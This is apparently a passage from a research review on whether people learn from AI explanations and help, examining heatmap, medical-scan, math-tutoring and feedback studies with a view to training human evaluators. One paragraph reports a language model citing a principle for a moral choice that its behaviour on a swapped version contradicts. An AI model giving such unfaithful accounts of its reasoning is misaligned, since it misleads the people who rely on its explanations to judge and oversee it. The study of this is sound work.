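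When explanations were less than 100% accurate, how well people said they understood the AI had little to do with how well they predicted. In the 70% group, 40% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 37% in the 55% group and 59% in the 100% group. A trainer would therefore learn very little from asking trainees whether they understood the AI.

None of these scores measure unaided performance, and in this task they couldn't, because even a person who knew the rule couldn't find the bump without the highlight. The test also came straight after practice, in a session that typically took 12 minutes, so it didn't measure retention. Since everyone had some kind of heatmap, the experiment can't show whether a bad heatmap is worse than none.

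### Earlier studies found no clear link

Before Baer and colleagues, researchers mostly studied this question by comparing existing heatmap methods. They scored each method's accuracy and checked whether the methods with better scores helped people more. One common score comes from blanking out the pixels that the heatmap marks as most important and measuring how far the AI's confidence falls. A large fall suggests that the heatmap marked the pixels the AI was relying on.

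In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues had 1,150 people study five pictures with an AI's verdicts and, in most groups, heatmaps. Participants then predicted the AI's verdicts on seven new pictures, and repeated the process twice with fresh examples. The test pictures had no heatmaps, although participants could look back at the five they had just studied. This makes the study a better guide to what people learn from explanations than one that keeps the heatmaps on screen during the test.

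The heatmaps helped most with an AI that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. By the last round, people who had studied heatmaps from a popular method called Grad-CAM predicted the AI's answers correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people who had seen no heatmaps. Heatmaps helped less with an AI that sorted leaves into two plant families, and no method helped significantly with an AI that often confused two species of fox.

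The accuracy scores didn't predict any of this. Where heatmaps did help, the methods with the best scores were among the least useful. Colin and colleagues think heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show which part of an image an AI uses but not what it detects there. If the highlight falls on the ears of both species, a learner still doesn't know which feature of the ears matters. Baer's participants also lacked this information, which may be why so many did poorly even with perfect heatmaps.

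Colin and colleagues also gave some people heatmaps that marked whatever was eye-catching in the picture and had no connection to the AI. In relative terms, these people were 5% less accurate than people without heatmaps on the dogs, 6% less accurate on the foxes, and 2% more accurate on the leaves. These results are too mixed to support the researchers' suggestion that a wrong explanation is worse than none.

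Other studies found similar mismatches. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025), 166 technology graduates estimated how often an image classifier would be right about different kinds of object. Grad-CAM heatmaps helped people most, with estimates off by 18 percentage points on average, against 20 and 21 for the other two methods. But one of those other methods did best on four of seven mathematical measures. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that heatmaps helped people notice some of the features an AI was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output on new images.

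*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested a task closer to live use, in which people decided whether to accept an AI's label for a picture. How well the heatmap located the object correlated only weakly with whether people decided correctly (0.22 at most). They often decided correctly when the heatmap missed the object, presumably because they could recognize it themselves.

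These findings may be compatible with those of Baer and colleagues. The earlier studies compared methods whose heatmaps differed in appearance and complexity as well as accuracy. The differences in accuracy were often small, and the scores only estimated it. Baer and colleagues varied accuracy alone, over a wide range, in a task where people had no other information to rely on. Large errors mattered there, but a trainer choosing between two explanation methods still can't assume that the one with the higher score will teach people more.

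### Slightly wrong every time, or completely wrong sometimes

In Baer's experiment, every heatmap in the 70% group was wrong by the same amount. But explanations can also average 70% accuracy when most are right and some are useless, and people might learn differently from those.

Highlights on 20 practice curves can average 70% overlap with the bump in different ways. In the version that Baer and colleagues tested, every highlight misses nine of the bump's 30 points, so the learner never sees a clean example. In the other version, 14 highlights are exactly right and six are nowhere near the bump. A learner in this second version who guesses that a highlighted peak means A would be right on all 14 good curves and, by luck, on about three of the six bad ones. Feedback would therefore confirm the right rule about 17 times out of 20, but an irrelevant rule only about ten times.

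A person who found the rule this way could expect to score about 85% on a test with the same mixture, far above the 54.4% that the real group averaged. But they might drop the rule the first time it failed, and they would have no warning of which highlights to distrust. Nobody seems to have run this version. Baer and colleagues also left open what happens when explanations are consistently biased. If every highlight sat too far to the right, a learner might work out that they should look further left, or might learn the wrong feature.

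Language models' explanations of their own answers seem closer to the mixed version. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models by having five other AIs predict how each would answer a slightly altered question. Reading the model's explanation of its original answer eliminated 11% to 37% of the predictors' errors, depending on the model. But in 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading it. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

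People may get less out of such explanations than these AI predictors did. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that language models can bypass the explanation when making such predictions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers. Its explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but raised their confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

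## Does it matter whether the AI helps during practice or during real work?

When the AI helps probably matters less than whether people still work through the cases themselves and what they would have learned from without it. In two experiments at a Chinese hospital, medical students diagnosed scans better on their own after an AI had helped them, either in a training workshop or while they were diagnosing. In studies of school mathematics and fractions, people who had AI help while working did worse afterwards than people who never had it.

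He, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the hospital experiments, reported in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*. They recruited 576 second-year master's students in medical sciences with no training in reading scans and asked them to judge from CT scans whether patients had lung cancer.

### Ten cases in a workshop, then thirty scans

All the students attended a one-hour lecture on lung disease, followed by a 25-minute workshop in which an instructor took them through ten real cases. They then diagnosed 30 scans and rated their confidence in each diagnosis. Half the scans showed cancers that doctors had confirmed after surgery, and half showed nodules (small growths) that had not changed significantly in three years.

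The AI was a commercial system trained on data from more than 40,000 patients. It outlined the suspicious nodule in green, listed seven features such as its volume and location, and gave a probability of cancer. If a probability of 50% or more counts as a prediction of cancer, the AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

Study 1 had 336 students and a two-by-two design. Half the students attended a workshop in which the instructor's materials included the AI's output. The others got similar information about each case without it. Within each half, 84 students then saw the AI's output beside the 30 scans and 84 worked without it.

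The workshop was practice. The 30 scans were closer to real work, because the students had to decide without an instructor and, as far as He and colleagues describe it, without being told which diagnoses were right. But no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

| When students had the AI | Correct diagnoses | Cancers caught | Harmless nodules called cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 78.8% | 43% |
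| In the workshop only | 71.0% | 74.7% | 33% |
| While diagnosing only | 75.5% | 70.5% | 20% |
| Both | 81.3% | 83.1% | 20% |

The last column follows from the other two, since half the scans showed cancer.

Only the first two groups diagnosed the scans alone, so only their results show what students had learned from the AI in the workshop. The gain was 3.2 percentage points, or about one more correct diagnosis in 30 scans, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 6.3 points. Students who had seen the AI's output in the workshop also became more cautious about diagnosing cancer, doing so for about 54% of scans, compared with 61% for students who never had the AI. In a standard signal-detection model, this caution would explain less than one point of the gain, so they had probably also become slightly better at telling which scans showed cancer. They may also have missed more cancers, but that difference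 could be due to chance.

The scores in the bottom two rows include the AI's help. Even the best group scored 81.3%, slightly below the 83.3% students would have scored by copying the AI's verdict every time.

He and colleagues do not report how often the AI was wrong in the ten workshop cases. If it erred as often as it did on the 30 scans, students would have seen one or two wrong verdicts. The workshop therefore tested practice with a mostly accurate AI and provides little evidence about what people learn from the AI's mistakes.

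### Learning while working

Study 2 tested whether students could also learn from the AI while they were diagnosing. It had 240 new students in three groups of 80. One group had no AI at any point. Another had no AI in the workshop, but saw the AI's full output beside the first 15 scans and then diagnosed the last 15 alone. The third saw the AI's outlines and probabilities in the workshop, but not the seven features, and diagnosed all 30 scans alone.

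On the last 15 scans, where nobody had the AI, students who had never used it were right 77.8% of the time. Students who had used it on the first 15 scans scored 87.7%, and students who had seen its probabilities in the workshop scored 82.4%. The ten-point gain from using the AI on the earlier scans is one and a half more correct diagnoses out of 15, with a 95% interval of 6 to 14 points. Confidence also matched accuracy better among these students than among those who never had the AI, but it did not improve in this way for the workshop group.

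As in the architecture experiment, people probably learned from the labels. Here the labels were probabilities, most of which favoured the correct answer. He and colleagues compare this to how a machine-learning system learns from labelled data.

They also say that the workshop helped less than it had in Study 1, and suggest that leaving out the features may have weakened the effect. Their figures don't support this. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points in Study 2, without the features, and by 3.2 points in Study 1. A score that weights each answer by the student's confidence rose less in Study 2 (12.8 against 20.5), but that score is a total over 15 scans in Study 2 and 30 in Study 1. Nobody in Study 2 saw the features in the workshop, so the experiment can't show whether they would have helped.

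Students who had the AI while diagnosing outscored those who had it in the workshop by five points. The groups differed in more than timing, so the gap doesn't show that people learn more from an AI on the job than in class. The students who used the AI while diagnosing saw its output on 15 scans instead of ten, saw the features, and had to reach their own diagnosis on each scan. They had also used the AI more recently when the unaided scans began. To isolate timing, an experiment would need to give both groups the same cases and the same output. It would also need a later test, since the unaided scans in Study 2 came straight after the assisted ones.

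### Did training help people reject bad advice?

Study 1 also offers some evidence on whether training helps people notice when the AI has misread a scan. Two groups saw the AI's output with all 30 scans, but only one of them had seen its output in the workshop.

On the 25 scans where the AI was right, students who had trained with it went against its verdict 15.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% for students who had not. On the five where it was wrong, they went against it 65.5% of the time, compared with 66.7%. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about eight points worse with training to five points better. It may be too narrow, because this test also treats every judgment as independent.

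So the trained students' whole advantage, almost six points of accuracy, came from accepting good advice more often. This helps oversight somewhat, since an evaluator who wrongly rejects fewer sound outputs wastes less time. But the students still accepted the AI's mistakes about as often as before.

He and colleagues also report a comparison in which training seems to help. In this comparison, the AI's verdict counts as cancer only if the probability was at least 95%. Students who had trained with the AI went against its wrong verdicts 81.2% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the others.

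The stricter cut-off changes what counts as a mistake by the AI. Suppose a patient has cancer and the AI gives a probability of 80%. At the usual cut-off the AI is right, but at the stricter one it has wrongly classified the nodule as harmless. The number of AI errors rises from five to 13, and at least eight of the 13 must be scans of this kind. A student who saw "80%" and diagnosed cancer was following the AI in the ordinary sense, but this comparison counts the student as having resisted it. The result therefore mostly repeats the finding in the table above that the trained students caught more cancers.

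Even without training, students rejected two-thirds of the AI's wrong verdicts, and in Study 2 the students who used it on the first 15 scans rejected 76% of them. This suggests to He and colleagues that students were evaluating the advice. They may be right, but the medical students in the tissue experiment rejected a similar share and would have done much better alone. The rejection rates need to be compared with how often students without the AI correctly diagnosed the same scans. If those students got 50% right, people with the AI were doing well, but if they got 90% right, the AI was leading people into its errors.

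### Three opinions and the same blind spot

Organisations often protect themselves against individual mistakes by asking several people. At the hospital, two doctors who disagree about a scan may ask a third to break the tie. To simulate this, He and colleagues put students from the same group into threes and took the majority verdict.

Students who had the AI only in the workshop were right about 71% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of three would be right about 80% of the time, using the formula *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), where *p* is each person's probability of being right. The simulated votes reached 73.3%. If all three members always made the same mistakes, the vote would have stayed at 71%, so voting gave these students only about a quarter of the benefit it would have with independent errors.

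| When students had the AI | Average student | Vote of three | Vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Study 1: workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Study 1: while diagnosing only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Study 1: both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| Study 2: never | 77.8% | 82.1% | 87.4% |
| Study 2: first 15 scans | 87.7% | 93.2% | 95.8% |
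| Study 2: workshop, without features | 82.4% | 86.1% | 91.9% |

The figures for Study 2 cover the last 15 scans, which everyone diagnosed alone.

He and colleagues conclude that training with an AI makes people's errors more alike, while using it on the job keeps their errors diverse. The evidence for the effect of training is thin. In Study 1, the vote fell 6.4 points short of the independent figure among students who had the AI in the workshop, and 5.1 points short among those who never had it. In Study 2, the shortfalls were 5.8 and 5.2 points. The paper reports these differences as statistically significant, but the tests compare 5,000 simulated runs that draw on the same students and scans. Enough runs will make almost any difference significant, and these tests can't show whether a new class of students would show the same pattern.

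Using the AI on the job cut the shortfall by about half in both studies, though in Study 2 this may be largely a side effect of higher accuracy. The researchers also counted, for each mistake a student made, how many others in the group had made it too. The average was 31.9 for students who never had the AI and 18.4 for those who had used it on the first 15 scans. This count falls as people improve, because there are fewer mistakes to share. If mistakes had been spread randomly across the scans, the averages would have been about 18 and 10, so both groups shared mistakes a little under twice as often as expected by chance. For students who had seen the AI in the workshop, the average was 29.4, about twice the chance level of 14.

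Higher accuracy also makes voting more effective. If 40% of people misread a scan, a majority vote of three will be wrong about 35% of the time. If practice halves the error rate on that scan to 20%, the vote will be wrong only about 10% of the time. Voting can therefore help more after practice even if people still make mistakes on the same scans, as long as fewer of them misread each one.

Students' mistakes seemed to overlap less while they were using the AI. For Study 1, an earlier version of the paper by He and colleagues reports shared-mistake counts of 47 for students with no AI and 26 for those who had it only while diagnosing. Chance would give about 27 and 20, so differences in accuracy explain only part of the drop.

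This suggests that three evaluators trained on the same AI may provide less protection than three independent evaluators, especially if the AI's errors are consistent. At the 26% error rate that remained after the biased AI was removed in the tissue experiment, a majority vote of three would be wrong about 17% of the time even if the evaluators' errors were independent.

### When help during work leaves people worse off

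In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school students mathematics practice with or without GPT-4. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment took place in about fifty classrooms at a school in Turkey, over four 90-minute sessions. Some students used only their textbooks and notes. Others had either a version of GPT-4 that behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT or one with instructions designed to protect learning.

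Students who used the ordinary version had practice grades 48% higher than those of students without AI, but their grades were 17% lower once the AI was removed. The protective version raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the later harm. Bastani and colleagues say that students without these safeguards tried to use the AI as a "crutch". Avoiding harm doesn't show that the protective version improved learning, though, and its users had no reported advantage afterwards despite their much higher practice grades.

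The same thing can happen within 15 minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults a series of fraction problems online. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and get the right answer. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems.

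In their first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of the final problems, and people who had worked alone solved 74%. This gap probably overstates the true difference, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, and the AI could help weak participants reach three. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only six of the 191 with it.

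The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone first without AI. Among the 585 people who remained, those with the AI solved 71% of the final problems and those without it solved 77% (p = .019). In the first experiment, AI users also skipped more problems at the end, but in the second the difference was small and not significant.

How people used the AI seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Sixty-one percent said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI, and those who reported not using it solved 89%. These groups had done about equally well on the pre-test, but people chose how to use the AI, so the differences might reflect motivation.

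He and colleagues group Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) with these two studies, as a case where people can copy an AI's code or other output. Liu and colleagues count it among the earlier studies with small samples.

Judging whether news is real is closer to an evaluator's work. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for four weeks. At each of three sessions, participants judged whether four headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone.

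Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points with the chatbot's help. But on the new items afterwards, people scored 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, mostly because they missed more fakes. Everyone used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group, and the decline could have come from boredom or harder items. Also, of the 105 people who started, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded ten.

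The test at the start of each session is a better measure of lasting skill, because people had not used the chatbot for two weeks. Accuracy on that test was 6.8 points lower in the final session than in the first, with a 95% interval from 15.3 points lower to 1.7 points higher. This is not clear evidence of lasting damage, but any improvement from a month of correct advice was probably small. Rani and colleagues suggest that dependence or fatigue during a session explains part of the steeper decline, and that people partly recover between sessions.

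Professionals can also get worse at a task after doing it with an AI's help. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023) studied 78 professional annotators who marked faces in videos so that software could blur them. One AI suggested only faces it was confident about, so it missed more of them. Another suggested many more, including some that weren't faces. When everyone later worked alone, the annotators who had used the cautious AI showed negative training effects. They had mostly accepted correct suggestions and added missing faces, while those using the other AI had more mistakes to reject. This suggests that the kinds of error an AI makes can affect what even experienced people learn on the job.

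### Why did the students in the hospital learn?

He and colleagues argue that students had to think about the scans because the AI did not give them finished work to paste in, whereas a chatbot lets a person submit an answer without understanding it. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because the students could also copy the AI's answers, though they often chose not to. A student who saw a 90% probability of cancer could have answered "cancer", and doing this throughout would have beaten the average of every group in Study 1.

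Their second explanation is that the scan stayed visible next to the AI's probability, so students could connect what they saw with the likely diagnosis. But the fractions also stayed in view in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. The tasks differ in how much people can learn from the answer. A student learns something about what cancer looks like from a labeled scan, and may notice a pattern after fifteen of them. Knowing that the answer to a fraction problem is 5/12 does little to show how to reach it, though a worked solution would show this to someone who reads it.

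An evaluator's work can involve both kinds of learning. Seeing many correctly labelled examples might help a trainee recognise toxic replies, even if the AI gives no reasons. But a trainee who has to check a physics derivation may never learn to find the false step if they only see "correct" and "incorrect".

Incentives may also have helped. The hospital students competed for prizes averaging $28, while Liu and colleagues told participants that their pay did not depend on correct answers. Only the top ten of 336 students won anything in Study 1, so the money alone seems a weak reason to study every scan. Medical students may have cared more about diagnosing cancer than online participants cared about fractions. No experiment here varied the reward, so its effect is unknown.

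The studies also differ in what people without AI could learn from. In the fractions experiments, anyone who gave a wrong answer saw the correct solution straight away. People without AI therefore got practice and corrections, while people who submitted the AI's answers got less of both. In the hospital, students without AI apparently diagnosed scans without learning whether they were right, so the AI gave students information they otherwise lacked. If this explanation is right, the hospital AI might have done no better than a teacher who simply revealed each diagnosis, and might have done worse.

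The news study by Rani and colleagues partly tests these explanations. People saw the pictures, made their own judgments and then heard the right answer, but they still didn't improve. They saw only four items with the chatbot in each session, which gave them little to learn from. The chatbot also searched the web for each headline. In a small trial before the study, it got every item right with both search and pictures, but fewer than half without search. Its reasons may therefore have been hard for people to use without the same tools. For example, learning that no news outlet has reported a story does not help someone spot the next fake picture by eye.

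None of this supports a general rule that an AI should help only in training or only during real work. A trainee who relies on the AI during practice may miss out on better practice, as people did with the fractions. During real work, the AI's verdicts may be the only labels available, and people can learn from them when most are right, though they may also learn the AI's consistent mistakes.

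## What must a learner do with an explanation for it to teach anything?

The learner probably has to use the explanation, for example to work out an answer or to see why their own answer was wrong. When an AI gives its answer and its reasons together, people can take the answer and ignore the reasons. In several experiments, people who got both made better decisions with the AI's help but learned little they could use without it.

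The hospital students learned from an AI whose verdicts were mostly right, so an explanation has to add to what the verdicts already teach.

### Working out the answer from a reason

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two pictured meals contained more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Participants answered three different questions about each of eight facts, first without help, then with help, and then without help again. The session typically took six minutes.

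The help people got varied from fact to fact. For some facts, they found out only whether their answer was right. For others, they then also read a one-sentence explanation. For the rest, they had a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant, whose format changed from one experiment to the next. Its answers were always right, although the researchers told people it was right only most of the time.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
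|---|---|---|---|
| People | 251 | 268 | 221 |
| What the AI gave | Answer and explanation | Answer and explanation, after the person had answered | Explanation only |
| Improvement while the AI helped | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Learning from the AI | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Learning from "right" or "wrong" | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Learning from "right" or "wrong" with an explanation | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

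Scores measure how much of the possible improvement people made, so someone who went from 50% to 75% correct would score 0.5. A score slightly above zero doesn't prove learning, because each person saw only two or three facts with each kind of help. On such short tests, the score tends to be positive for anyone who already knows more than half the answers. Comparing scores between kinds of help is more informative.

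All three AI formats improved people's answers at the time. But people learned no more from the AI's answer and explanation together than from hearing only "right" or "wrong". They learned significantly more from the explanation alone than from hearing "right" or "wrong" (p = .0007), and about as much as from feedback with an explanation. A replication of the third experiment with at least 270 new people gave the same results.

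The explanation "Avocados are a significant source of fat" doesn't name a meal, so a person has to find the meal that contains avocado and draw the conclusion. This step is small, but people who already have the answer don't need to take it.

Gajos and Mamykina never compared the explanation alone with the answer plus explanation within a single experiment. Most people in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, while most in the third were paid, which could have affected the results. The replication used only volunteers and found the same benefit, so recruitment probably doesn't explain it. The screen design might explain it, because green arrows pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the answer in the other AI formats.

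The researchers attribute the learning to deeper thinking about the explanation, but they inferred this from the learning itself and didn't measure how deeply people thought. One result supports their inference. People who said they enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the explanation alone (0.39) than people who enjoy it less (0.26), though the two groups didn't differ significantly with the other kinds of help.

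People may also skip explanations because reading them isn't worth the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which an AI suggested maze exits to a total of 731 people. Explanations reduced overreliance in hard mazes but not in easy ones, and they helped more when they were easy to check. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when correct answers paid more. None of the studies tested learning, but a trainee with little reason to check an explanation is unlikely to learn much from it.

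Withholding the answer is less clearly helpful when the AI is sometimes wrong. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), an AI gave wrong recommendations on six of 21 questions about exercise. Software tuned to maximise learning chose when people got an explanation alone, an answer with an explanation, help on request, or no help. In the first experiment, with 316 people, those using this software did no better on later unaided questions than those who always got an answer with an explanation. In the second, with 964 people, those using it learned no more than those using software tuned for accuracy. Because the software mixed several formats, these results don't show that explanations alone fail, but Buçinca and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is a lack of formats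 that reliably improve learning.

### Explanations that added nothing to the answer

*Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024) found no lasting benefit from explanations of pictures. In the study, 1,200 people were asked to tell apart three similar species of wild bee. Everyone classified ten photographs alone, then ten with help from an AI that sometimes got the species wrong, then ten more alone.

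All six groups saw the AI's verdict, and five also saw how confident it was. Four of those five also got an explanation. Two of these groups saw coloured patches showing which visual features, such as a fuzzy orange back, the AI had treated as relevant. The other two saw three similar photographs that the AI had classified the same way.

Accuracy rose with the AI's help in every group and then returned to about its original level. People who saw explanations did no better than people who saw only verdicts, with the AI or afterwards. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its verdict repeated its answer 47% of the time. The rates were 45% and 48% for people shown coloured patches, and 63% and 69% for people shown similar photographs. A photograph of a similar-looking bee may persuade people even when the AI has misclassified the bee they are trying to identify.

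This result is weaker evidence against learning than it seems, because no group worked without AI throughout. Participants earned six cents for each set of tasks, and they may have been tired by the last ten photographs. If tiredness lowered scores by five points and learning raised them by five, the results would look the same as if neither had happened. The finding that explanations added nothing beyond the verdicts is more secure, since all the groups had the same chance to get tired.

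Nobody told these people whether they or the AI had been right, and they could classify a bee without using the explanation. The first nutrition experiment was similar in both respects.

### Comparing the right answer with a likely mistake

An AI can give its answer and still teach something if its explanation addresses the mistake a person is likely to make. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters such as Natalie, who is 62, not very active, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible.

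An ordinary explanation listed everything that made pilates suitable for Natalie. In a contrastive explanation, people first read that many would choose resistance training, and then that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers predicted the most likely mistake for each character with a simple model trained on earlier participants' unaided choices.

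Participants answered five questions alone, 14 with one kind of help, and five more alone. The scores below are adjusted for how well people did on the first five. Guessing would score about 14%.

| Help during practice | Unaided score afterwards | Share of the AI's wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Comparison with a likely mistake | 47% | 58% |
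| Comparison with a random alternative | 41% | 54% |
| Comparison with the person's own answer | 43% | 59% |

People who saw comparisons with a likely mistake outscored people who saw ordinary explanations by less than half a question on a five-question test taken minutes later (p = .02). People who saw ordinary explanations didn't do significantly better than people who had no AI after correction for multiple comparisons, although the estimate suggests a small benefit.

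The comparisons with no AI may also overstate the benefit of AI. Buçinca and colleagues describe excluding people who scored below 20%, but only from the groups with AI help, which would raise those groups' averages. This exclusion should matter much less when comparing one kind of explanation with another.

Choosing the right mistake to discuss may matter. Comparisons with likely mistakes taught people somewhat more than comparisons with random alternatives, but the evidence is uncertain (p = .09). The contrastive explanations also left out features the two exercises shared, so they were more focused than the ordinary ones. The experiment therefore directly tested the combined effect of contrast and narrower focus, and it is still an inference that people learned by comparing reasons.

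The AI was wrong on four of the 14 practice questions. On those four, it recommended the most likely human mistake and compared it with the second most likely one, so the explanation argued for one wrong answer over another. People with AI help answered these questions correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people working alone.

Contrastive explanations improved people's later decisions but didn't make them any better at rejecting the AI's wrong suggestions, and an evaluator needs both skills. The published scores also don't show whether people later repeated the mistakes the AI had recommended, so bias transmission could have reduced their gains.

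A similar explanation for trainee evaluators might start with why many people accept the violin argument, which is that its conclusion is correct, and then point out that the argument discusses amplitude instead of frequency. No one has tested whether this would help them judge other arguments.

### Answering before seeing the explanation

Trying a problem first might make people more interested in the explanation, but the experiments disagree about whether it helps. In the second nutrition experiment, people answered before the AI gave its answer and explanation, but they learned no more than from hearing "right" or "wrong". Buçinca and colleagues found that comparing the AI's choice with each person's own answer taught no more than comparing it with a predicted mistake. Answering first also left people feeling less competent and less free to choose.

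In mathematics, trying first did help. Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Math Education with Large Language Models*, gave people practice problems and then tested them on similar ones without help. In their first experiment, 1,200 participants attempted each practice problem either before or after seeing the correct answer, and some also saw an explanation from a language model. Explanations improved test scores in both orders, but most for people who had tried first.

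The mathematics learners found out the correct answer, whereas people in the second nutrition experiment got a suggestion from an AI they had been warned about, so they couldn't tell from a disagreement who was wrong. Answering first may help mainly when learners then see the correct answer. The experiments also differed in subject, length and kind of explanation, so this is only one possible reason for the conflicting results.

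Learners have to do more to write an explanation than to read one. In *Practice Less, Explain More* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), 92 people practised calculus for an hour. Some wrote explanations and got feedback from a language model, some picked explanations from a menu, and some did neither. All three groups improved by similar amounts on the final test. The people who had written explanations gave better ones on some new kinds of problem, but their advantage across all the explanations in the test wasn't quite significant (p = .057). Practice at writing explanations could still be useful to an evaluator, who has to explain why an output is wrong as well as reject it.

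Other studies have looked at how people choose to use an AI. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people). *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning* (2026) found that students did better alone afterwards if their requests had shifted during the session from getting or checking answers towards understanding. These patterns fit the experiments but, as with the fraction problems, they might reflect motivation. The school experiment in Turkey is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the AI. According to *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a formal theory of how people learn by checking, the version that largely avoided harm gave hints instead of answers.

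### Finding out what was right

The second nutrition experiment directly tested how much it matters to learn the truth. In two of its conditions, people answered first and then read the same explanation. For some facts, the explanation came with "Correct" or "Not quite". For others, it came with the Meal Assistant's suggested answer, which was just as accurate. Learning scores were 0.35 with the confirmed result and 0.12 with the AI's suggestion, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

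But the researchers changed more than whether people knew the truth. The feedback didn't come from an AI, and people who saw the AI's suggestion could still change their answer. People may have trusted the feedback more, or treated the suggestion as something to accept or reject rather than learn from. Hearing only "right" or "wrong" also taught people little in this task, so they seem to have benefited from having both the truth and a reason for it.

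A much larger set of studies supports the same conclusion, though people in these studies made their decisions with the AI still present. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with an AI against people and AIs working alone. For each of 370 comparisons, it measured whether the person and AI together did better or worse than the better of the two alone.

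When people had explanations and outcome feedback, the combination did about 0.30 standard deviations better (95% interval −0.18 to +0.48). When they had explanations but no feedback, it did 0.31 worse (−0.48 to −0.11). In studies without explanations, feedback had no clear effect.

A plausible reason is that explanations make an AI sound convincing whether it is right or wrong, and feedback teaches people which explanations to distrust. For example, someone can notice that an AI judging customer reviews is often wrong when it confidently mentions irony, and start checking those remarks more carefully. This would help them understand the AI better, possibly without teaching them anything about the reviews.

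But none of the 74 studies randomly gave some participants feedback and withheld it from others. Only ten gave feedback, and just four of those also used explanations. Researchers may give feedback mostly on tasks with clear answers, where people may also find an AI's reasons easier to check. The tasks could then account for the better results even if feedback did nothing. The re-analysis adjusted for other known differences, one at a time, and the direction of the results didn't change. But it couldn't adjust for differences that nobody had recorded, and with so few relevant studies, even one unusual task could strongly influence the results.

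Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, did assign both feedback and explanations at random. Across two experiments, 1,511 participants predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, then revised their predictions with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Some saw bar charts of the factors behind the AI's predictions, and some learned the couple's actual decision after each revised prediction.

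Explanations had no clear effect on accuracy, with or without feedback. Feedback improved accuracy a little in the first experiment but not clearly in the second. So the pattern from the 74 studies did not appear in the one experiment here that tested the combination directly.

The dating study may have been a poor test of learning from reasons. A bar chart showing that attractiveness matters more than ambition gives the reader little to check. Dating is also unpredictable, so one outcome reveals little about whether a prediction was sensible. After getting feedback, people went beyond the AI's advice more often (21%, up from 8%) and moved in the opposite direction more often (7%, up from 3%), perhaps because they were overreacting to single results. An evaluator judging whether a reply might upset someone could face the same problem, though one checking arithmetic would get much clearer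 feedback.

Ahn and colleagues also measured accuracy only while people had the AI's help. None of these experiments gave people a mix of sound and flawed explanations, randomly varied whether they learned which were which, and then tested them without the AI, though for a trainer that is the most important missing comparison.

### When the explanation itself is wrong

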